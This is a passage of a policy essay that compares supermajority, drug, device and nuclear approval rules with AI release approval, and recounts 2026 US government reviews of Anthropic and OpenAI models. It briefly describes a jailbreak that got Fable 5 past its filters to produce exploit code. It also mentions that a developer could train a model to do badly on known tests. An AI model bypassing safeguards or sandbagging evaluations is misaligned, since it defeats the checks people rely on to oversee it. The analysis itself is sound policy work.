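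But Proposition 25 also permanently docked legislators' pay and expenses for every day after 15 June without a budget. And in January 2011 a Democrat, Jerry Brown, replaced the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, so Democrats now held the governorship and both houses. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, cites a 2012 study that found no relationship between supermajority rules and late budgets, and found that divided government was a better predictor. The study could have missed a real effect because so few states have ever had such a rule, but California's experience can't settle the question either.

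Whatever the cause of the delays, a budget always passed eventually, but the state left some of its bills unpaid until then.

The rule probably didn't block much wasteful spending in return. The columnist described the majority party spending whole summers buying the minority party's votes with projects for those members' home districts. The Tax Policy Center also cites a 2015 study covering 1970 to 2007, which found that in states with many legislative districts, a supermajority rule was more likely to increase spending than to restrain it. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of bargaining, but McGinnis and Rappaport's argument that a higher threshold filters out bad spending looks weaker if the threshold also leads to bad spending.

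The pay penalty is an alternative to lowering the required share. Alder's board might decide sooner if its members lost their fees for each week they were late, although they might also read the evidence less carefully. A penalty that applies whether they approve or reject at least doesn't push them towards approval.

### School bonds that most voters wanted

California's school districts borrow for new buildings and repairs by asking local voters to approve a bond, which property taxes then repay. Until 2001 a bond needed two thirds of the vote. Education Week (2000) reported that, of the 776 bonds put to voters since 1986, 40 percent won a majority but fell short of two thirds, and a majority opposed only 6 percent. The rule therefore blocked about 310 bonds that most voters supported, while about 47 would have failed under a simple majority too. This is closer to deadlock than the budget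 was, although a district could try again at a later election.

In November 2000 voters approved Proposition 39, which cut the threshold to 55 percent. According to PPIC's *LAUSD's Measure EE and the Parcel Tax Vote Threshold*, the share of bonds that passed rose from 62 percent in the five years before the change to 79 percent in the five years after.

Boyson and Liu (2023), in *Getting the Vote*, asked whether the newly passable bonds were worse than the others. They identified districts whose earlier bonds had averaged between 55 and 66.67 percent of the vote, which was too little under the old rule but enough under the new one. They compared outcomes after these districts passed bonds with outcomes in other districts, most of which had always cleared two thirds. The formerly blocked districts passed smaller bonds but had larger improvements in test scores and home prices afterward. The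 difference in test scores peaked after three years, and home prices responded most after three to six. Boyson and Liu conclude that the two-thirds threshold was arbitrary and too strict.

This is unusually good evidence that a supermajority rule blocked useful decisions, because most studies only count what passed, but it has two weaknesses. In a separate test, Boyson and Liu compared districts whose bonds narrowly passed with districts whose bonds narrowly failed. Spending and home prices rose after a bond passed in every version of the comparison, but test scores rose only when it included elections decided by up to 20 or 30 points. They found no effect on test scores among elections within 10 points of the passing threshold, where the districts were most alike. They also couldn't weigh the benefits against the full cost to taxpayers, so they can't be certain the bonds were worth the money.

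A high threshold may force officials to explain why they need a bond, as opponents of a lower one argued, but voters also respond to the ballot's wording. Boyson and Liu analysed the wording of 1,228 ballots and found that words such as "aging" and "deteriorating" increased support, even among ballots proposing the same repairs. Mentioning a tax increase reduced approval by 3.4 percent. Near a threshold, a good description can matter as much as a good project, and a company applying for release approval would presumably learn this quickly.

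Under Proposition 39, a district can choose the easier 55 percent threshold only if it accepts extra administrative duties, according to Ed-Data, a site that publishes data on California's schools. These include regular audits and a citizens' oversight committee, so some of the later improvements might come from better supervision of the money. A similar exchange could suit Alder's board, which might accept 12 yes votes out of 20 instead of 15 if outsiders audited the safeguards after release.

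### Taxes under a two-thirds rule

Supermajority rules are more common for taxes than for budgets, but their effect is hard to measure. In *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea*, Leachman, Johnson and Grundman point out that states with strict rules levy taxes at almost the same level as other states. They wrote for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which campaigns against such rules. Equal tax levels could also mean that the rules are holding taxes down, if states prone to high taxes are the most likely to adopt them.

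Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, tried to separate the effect of supermajority rules from that of states' attitudes to taxation. He controlled for each state's lasting attitudes, then used the fact that some state constitutions are harder to amend than others. That difficulty affects whether a state gets a supermajority rule but presumably has little to do with how much its people like taxes. He concluded that the rules had significantly reduced taxes.

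*The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (Lee, 2014) estimates that the state's supermajority rule lowered its taxes, excluding property tax, by an average of $1.44 per $100 of personal income, or 21 percent, from 1979 to 2008. The paper compares California with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble California before the rule. The 1978 measure that introduced the rule also capped property taxes, so the estimate may include some effects of the cap.

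*Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?* (Lee, 2021) used data from many states and found that the effect of these requirements is strongest at first and fades about ten years after a rule begins. It also found that fees didn't explain the decline, though both sides had assumed that states get around the rules by charging fees instead of raising taxes.

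A two-thirds rule can also lose its original purpose when one party grows large enough to meet the threshold alone. The Hoover Institution notes that Democrats now hold two thirds of both houses in California, so the deciding vote on a tax belongs to a member of the majority party, and the minority party no longer has a veto. The same would happen on Alder's board if the company's managers appointed most of the members. A two-thirds requirement protects outsiders only if people who share their interests hold at least a third of the seats.

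These estimates show that supermajority rules can prevent decisions, but not whether those decisions would have been bad. Someone who thinks governments waste money will see a 21 percent cut as a success, while someone who wanted better schools or roads will see it as a loss. The bond study offers better evidence on that question because it tracked test scores and home prices.

### Unanimity in the European Union

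In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states vote on new laws. Over several decades the EU has moved many subjects from unanimity to qualified majority, a weighted supermajority that one government can't block alone. Koenig and Schulz (1997) studied every proposal for binding EU law from 1984 to 1994 and found that qualified majority shortened the time to a decision. Golub (2007) found serious flaws in the methods of four studies of decision speed, but in his own analysis he also found that qualified majority sped up the most important kinds of law.

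Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, sought a cleaner test by comparing subjects whose rules changed under the Treaty of Lisbon on 1 December 2009 with subjects whose rules didn't. For each group, Häge measured how long the Council took to reach its first decision on proposals made between 2005 and 2011.

| What the treaty did | Median days before | Median days after |
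|---|---|---|
| Replaced unanimity with qualified majority | 580 | 596 |
| Kept unanimity | 362 | 330 |
| Kept qualified majority | 433 | 449 |
| Gave the European Parliament equal power over the law | 251 | 581 |

Dropping unanimity made no significant difference to how fast the Council decided. But for most of the proposals that lost the unanimity rule, Parliament also became powerful, which tends to slow the Council down. The two effects may have cancelled out, and Häge concludes that the data can't separate them. Only 90 proposals fell under a changed voting rule, which is a small number for this purpose.

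Agriculture and fisheries show the effect of Parliament's new role more clearly, because the Council already decided those subjects by qualified majority and only Parliament's role changed. The median time there rose from 223 days to at least 544. Häge had very few unaffected farming laws to compare with, but the increase is so large that Parliament's new role probably explains much of it. This suggests that adding a second body with a veto can delay decisions more than requiring more votes in the first. Sending Heron to a company board, then an outside evaluator and then a regulator should have the same effect.

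Studies of speed measure deadlock poorly because officials may never propose a law they expect one government to veto, and such laws don't appear in the data. According to Newswav's *Is the EU trapped in its own unanimity rule?*, governments have increasingly used their vetoes to extract concessions on other matters since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The unanimity rule is also hard to remove because every government would have to agree to give up its veto. MIRI's proposed AI agreement would be difficult to change for the same reason.

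### How much proof a new drug should need

The best-known example of a strict rule preventing harm comes from drug approval. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more, and each request restarted the agency's 60-day deadline for refusing the application. Late in 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States.

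People know how much harm Kelsey prevented only because other countries had approved thalidomide. When every regulator refuses a product, nobody finds out how much harm it would have done. The delay and the applicant's expenses are easy to see, so comparisons of costs and benefits tend to make strict rules look worse than they are. However, patients who die waiting for a good drug are also hard to identify, so these comparisons can miss some of the harm strict rules cause.

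The present standard of proof for approving a drug takes no account of how serious the illness is. A company tests its drug against a placebo or an existing treatment, and the usual threshold gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses US public health data on the severity of each disease to calculate the threshold that would do the least total harm to patients, counting both useless drugs approved and good drugs rejected. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the present rule.

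An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), gives 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The reasoning is that a dying patient loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. The method also counts people in the trial who get the worse treatment, and it calls for larger trials when more patients are waiting for the result.

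As a simplified example, suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones, in trials large enough for 80 of the good ones to meet the standard threshold for approval.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.3 | 28 |
| 2.5% (standard) | 2.5 | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | 2 |

Loosening the approval threshold from 2.5 to 25 percent approves about 22 more useless drugs and about 18 more good ones. This is worthwhile if rejecting a good drug does at least 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one. Tightening the threshold to 1.3 percent rejects about one more useless drug and eight more good ones, which is worthwhile only if approving a useless drug does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

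This work supports basing the burden of proof on the stakes, including the harm of refusing approval, and not on capability alone. A model that could speed up research into pancreatic cancer would deserve some of the leniency that Isakov and colleagues recommend for drugs that treat it.

Only some of this carries over to Heron, though. A patient who takes a risky cancer drug might be saved by it, whereas someone killed in an epidemic that Heron helped to start may have had nothing to gain from Heron. The calculation also assumes that a wrongly approved drug is one that doesn't work and has side effects. Thalidomide was much worse than that, and most of its victims were children who had never chosen to take it.

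### Medical devices in lighter classes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, must run clinical trials, and approval costs $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices must show that the device resembles one already on sale, and this process costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Class I requires little more than registration, which takes less than a month. A markedly new kind of device usually starts in Class III, and the FDA may move it to a lower class once it has a safety record.

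Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical device to a less strictly regulated class, comparing them with similar types that it did not move. For example, daily-wear soft contact lenses went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
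| Patent filings | Up 200% | Up 40% |
| Entry by firms new to devices | Tenfold increase | Up 200% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No measurable change | Down 25% |
| Reported injuries and failures | No significant increase | Down |

Smaller and less experienced firms increased their inventive activity the most. The stricter classes had apparently kept many of them out, an effect that counts of refused applications don't measure.

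Rogers attributes the surprising drop in injuries after lighter approval to lawsuits. FDA approval protects a manufacturer from many claims by injured patients. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that protection, which gave it more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which can't use bankruptcy to escape a big claim as easily as small ones can. In a later case, where the devices had no legal protection to lose, safety hardly changed. In the latest version of the study, Rogers (2025) reports that severe injuries and failures don't increase after a move, and that they fall for mature technologies and where firms face more liability.

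The stricter class therefore seems to have prevented little harm from these devices. But the FDA didn't choose them at random. In 1995, for instance, Congress told the agency to find devices to deregulate, so it scored every Class II type by its yearly number of reported problems and deregulated those with low scores. Rogers made the estimate fairer by comparing them with devices that would have scored similarly. It still applies only to products with a good record, and he didn't study what would happen if a new implant skipped its trials.

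Lawsuits would also be a weaker substitute for approval of frontier models, because in a catastrophe even a large developer would be in the same position as Rogers's small firms. Liability does work well for the travel firm's wrong refunds.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34 percent longer in approval than later ones, an extra 7.2 months. She estimates that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Firms short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among the makers of first devices than among the makers of later ones, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

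Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once the FDA published clear guidelines. Part of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody knew what evidence would be enough. That is unlikely to protect anyone, whereas time spent understanding unfamiliar technology might have improved safety.

The first model to reach a new capability threshold could face the same problem. A regulator could shorten the wait by publishing its tests before any model reaches the threshold. It would still need to be able to add tests for new risks, though, and each addition would bring back some of the uncertainty.

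### Why reactors take so long

People who warn against licensing AI often point to nuclear power. NuScale Power applied for US certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale says the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. The commission's engineers had finished a favourable safety evaluation in August 2020, so the remaining legal process took more than two of the six years.

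But NuScale and its customers cancelled the first plant in November 2023 after the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, not because of the licence. At two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, most of the cost overrun also came after licensing. They received their licences in February 2012, almost four years after the application, and started commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

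People have long disagreed about how much regulation adds to the cost of nuclear plants. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blamed constantly changing safety rules for a fourfold rise in the price of American plants, after adjusting for inflation. When a rule changed halfway through construction, workers had to tear out and rebuild finished work.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke the costs down and found more mixed causes. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the soft costs may be an indirect result of regulation, since rebuilding to meet new rules also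 requires supervision, so the breakdown only partly settles the dispute.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other places, and in South Korea they fell. Nuclear power therefore doesn't have to become more expensive as safety standards rise. But South Korea also built the same design repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

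The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania gives some idea of what strict standards prevented. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The comparison supports requiring containment buildings, but it doesn't show that a six-year review is better than a three-year one. When cost kept plants from being built, more electricity came from coal, which also kills people.

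The most useful warning for AI is that changing the rules midway can be expensive. If a regulator set new security requirements for Heron after Alder had built its computing centre, Alder might have to rebuild part of it, as the reactor builders did. The regulator could avoid much of that expense by settling such requirements before the Training Authorization, while leaving the release decision open until test results arrive.

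### Products that last months and copies that last forever

Frontier AI shares two features with these cases. A new model may have abilities that nobody has seen in use, which is a reason to start with strict approval, as with a device that has no safety record. Much of the possible harm also falls on people who never chose the product, as it does with reactors. Both features make the stricter examples more relevant to AI than the reclassified devices are.

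The FDA took about ten years to move contact lenses to a less strictly regulated class, but developers replace frontier models within months. Heron would be out of use before a regulator had ten years of safety data on it. Regulators would have to count evidence from one model towards the next, which is reasonable for a small update but risky for a large jump in capability.

Delay also looks worse when products have short lives. A 7.2-month delay takes up 6 percent of the sales life of a device that sells for ten years, but 60 percent of Heron's time as Alder's best model if that would last only a year. The loss doesn't grow with each new model if every release waits 7.2 months and Alder can train the next model in the meantime, because users then stay 7.2 months behind where they would have been. It does grow if companies need experience from one release to build the next, or if rivals who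 don't wait take their customers.

The other difference is whether anyone can undo a mistake. A manufacturer can recall a device, a regulator can shut down a reactor, and a legislature can pass a different budget next year. That makes it fairly safe to relax a rule and watch what happens, as the FDA did with ventilator tubing. Alder could do the same with Heron as long as it runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. Heron's good record as a hosted service would justify easier approval for the next hosted model, but it would be a much weaker reason to ease approval for publishing the weights.

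## The United States government's review of new models in 2026

The closest thing so far to a real-world test of strict release approval for AI took place in the United States in the summer of 2026. Officials held back the most capable models of two companies but not weaker models, and lifted the hold after more testing. Congress had passed no law setting up such a review, and the officials had no published procedure.

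### From 90 days to 30

The government was concerned that new models could be used for hacking. The Information reported that in April Anthropic had given Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, only to selected partners. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements with frontier developers to test models before release. A planned executive order would have added a classified test and a group of early users whom the government would help choose.

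President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and give China the lead.

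The draft allowed up to 90 days of review. If Heron is Alder's best model for only a year, a 90-day review would take up a quarter of its useful life. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, 90-day reviews would also keep about six models waiting at any one time, and 30-day reviews about two.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June with a limit of 30 days. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government about a model still under development. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether the model passes the threshold.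 The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, who have no vote.

The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

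All of this is voluntary, but the order's statement that it does not create a licensing requirement covers only its section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

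Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's filters. Amazon reported it to officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to the Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the terms of a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. No foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

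A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers a 2018 export law the most likely legal basis for the letter. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for anything that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

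On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### The preview of GPT-5.6

The government's review of OpenAI's model began before its review of Anthropic's had ended. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that other models with similar capability were being treated the same way.

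The limited preview began on 26 June. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and got feedback on them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that its top version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's April model on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. But Sol had not reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. In tests on the software behind two web browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such a process the "long-term default".

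CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that the administration had given the green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

That may well be right legally. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and in June an administration official had told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. A company that waits for an answer because it expects trouble otherwise is in practice waiting for approval.

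### What the waiting cost

| Model | Who waited | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | About 14 |
| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June | 1 July | About 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside the approved preview | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

These delays are short compared with those for drugs or reactors. If a model would be its maker's best for a year, an 18-day delay takes up about 5 percent of that time. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the company's other models stayed available, which limited the loss. Neither of Anthropic's two statements includes figures for lost revenue or lost customers.

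The government's request probably caused only part of GPT-5.6's 13-day delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI was planning two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, and the company cited its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release.

The loss of access also disrupted security work. Mythos 5's users were organisations that look for software flaws in order to repair them, and they had to do without it for two weeks. Some waited longer, since on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

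An unexpected interruption does harm that a count of days doesn't measure. The law firm Skadden advises developers to allow for a possible 30-day review in their release plans (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). A hospital or a bank can also plan around such a review, but not around a model that disappears without warning on a Friday night.

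### What the reviews found and changed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

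If they are right, taking Fable down removed almost no danger, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. But this evidence comes from the company under suspicion and an expert it approached, and the government never published its own. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

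The review led Anthropic to train a new filter, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considers both extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with the tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

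The most useful result may be a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

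Much less is public about GPT-5.6. Axios' account of its approval mentions additional tests and meetings, but not any flaws the tests found or changes OpenAI had to make. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order.

### The unpublished framework

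The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. A White House official confirmed that they finished on time but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August officials described the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

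Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that it covers only models that are closed-source (their makers keep the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

So the review gets stricter as capability rises only for models whose makers keep control of them. This is backwards, because Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

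The practical explanation for the exemption is that the best-known open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has no power over their makers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But that doesn't explain exempting an American company that plans to publish its weights. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the scheme to open models.

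Secrecy also disadvantages smaller developers. Companies at the August meeting know roughly what to expect, while a smaller developer can't tell whether its next model will be covered or which "trusted partners" would see it first. Fortune (2026) found smaller labs unhappy about this, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that by early September the dispute had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies.

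The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without knowing which companies are taking part, an outsider can't work out how many models the government has reviewed, let alone how often a review found a problem.

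At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its main parts as stronger internal controls, independent audits, and a board-level committee at each company to read reports on those controls. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. It could keep boards better informed, but it doesn't require anyone's approval before a release. It also didn't give the summer's improvised approvals a legal basis, and Trump still opposed legislation.

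### A needed check, or a licence without a law

The case for the government's action starts with what the model can do. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. According to DW, US officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services would use such models to find weaknesses. If Amazon's technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with an account could have used those abilities.

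The officials who took Amazon's call on a Thursday night couldn't yet know how serious the jailbreak was. Suspending a model before investigating is reasonable under that kind of uncertainty, as long as the suspension is short.

Critics object mostly to how the government carried out the review. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were turning old legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who also criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, described an informal licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Without published criteria or an appeal, a government could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it. The June order would not help the disfavoured company, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

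The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. The government's similar treatment of OpenAI two weeks after its order to Anthropic counts against that suspicion, though OpenAI received only a request. The public evidence can't settle whether Anthropic was singled out, which is a drawback of secrecy even if the officials acted in good faith.

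Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every developer's models could be recalled over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, since every developer's safeguards have such gaps. That seems right to me, and a standard that every model fails would also give the official who applies it complete discretion over which models to recall.

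Both sides have a point, and they are largely arguing about different things. The danger justifies giving the government the power to act quickly. It may also justify keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. I don't see how it justifies hiding the deadlines, the names of the companies taking part, or the general reasons for a refusal.

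Sacks had wanted to avoid a de facto licence. Five days after his call, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the government would act through back channels and under pressure. They supported the voluntary review despite its drawbacks, including that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others. The takedown of Fable came 17 days after their article, when Trump had signed the order but the process it called for did not yet exist.

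### The price of a quick decision

The takedown had an extremely low decision cost, in Buchanan and Tullock's terms, because less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. A review board of 20 people might have taken longer to decide.

The external cost was correspondingly high. A single department could impose its decision on everybody, just as any resident in the book's example could order street repairs. A French company that relied on Fable had no say in losing it. If the same officials had approved a dangerous model because they liked its maker, the people it harmed would have had no say either. A source told Axios that companies take part in the review to stay in the government's "good graces", but a company's standing with the government is a poor basis for judging whether its model is safe.

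A small group of decision-makers is also easier to lobby. Sacks apparently stopped an executive order with one phone call, and calls from half a dozen companies led to Fable being taken down. Some of those callers may have been Anthropic's competitors. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it is a major investor in Anthropic, whose product it reported.

Adding more offices would help less if they all answered to the same president. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office decides wrongly on one model in ten for reasons unrelated to safety. If three independent offices voted and two had to agree, the rate of wrong decisions would fall to 2.8 percent. But if all three answered to the same president and the bad reason came from him, the rate would stay at 10 percent.

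The added offices would still cause delay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. This approach comes close to giving each part a veto. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models.

A better arrangement would let one office act alone, but only briefly, as with the emergency limits in MIRI's proposed treaty. If the Commerce Department's order had expired after seven days unless a judge approved it, officials would have had to show their evidence to someone outside the administration by 19 June. If that evidence was as weak as Anthropic claims, Fable's users could have regained access to the model up to 12 days sooner.

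An unreleased model needs a different protection, because there is no suspension to expire. A rule could have required the government to either refuse in writing by a fixed date or let OpenAI launch. OpenAI had no such guarantee in June and could only hope the wait would be a couple of weeks.

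## Avoiding approval, and the pressure of competition

OpenAI waited for the government's answer in June because going ahead looked riskier. But a company or user facing a strict rule can often arrange things so that the rule doesn't apply. The cost model used a fixed share of projects that avoid approval, but in practice that share depends on how much avoiding it saves and on what rivals are doing.

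Some avoidance is lawful. Alder breaks no law if it trains Heron with slightly less computing power than the threshold for approval, but it would break the law by lying about the amount. Inspections and fines can deter lying, but lawful avoidance stops only when somebody changes the rule or makes it easier to comply.

### Staying just below the line

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many firms stay just below that size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. For a firm with 50 or more employees, they were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The loss to the whole economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and small firms gained. These estimates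 don't settle whether the laws were worth having, but they show that a fairly small burden can be expensive when firms limit their size to avoid it.

There is much less evidence on AI training runs. To find a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, a researcher would need accurate training compute figures for many models, and leading developers rarely publish them. Developers also do few frontier training runs, so even a real cluster would be hard to distinguish from chance.

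Developers at the frontier probably can't stay below a threshold for long. To explain its research threshold, Anthropic's policy uses the example of a normal year in which computing and training efficiency each grow threefold. If Alder froze its computing to avoid a rule, efficiency gains would still make its training 9 times as effective after two years. A rival that also tripled its computing each year would reach 81 times. Alder would fall far behind, so it would probably cross the threshold and accept the review. A company content to follow the leaders has much more reason to stay below it.

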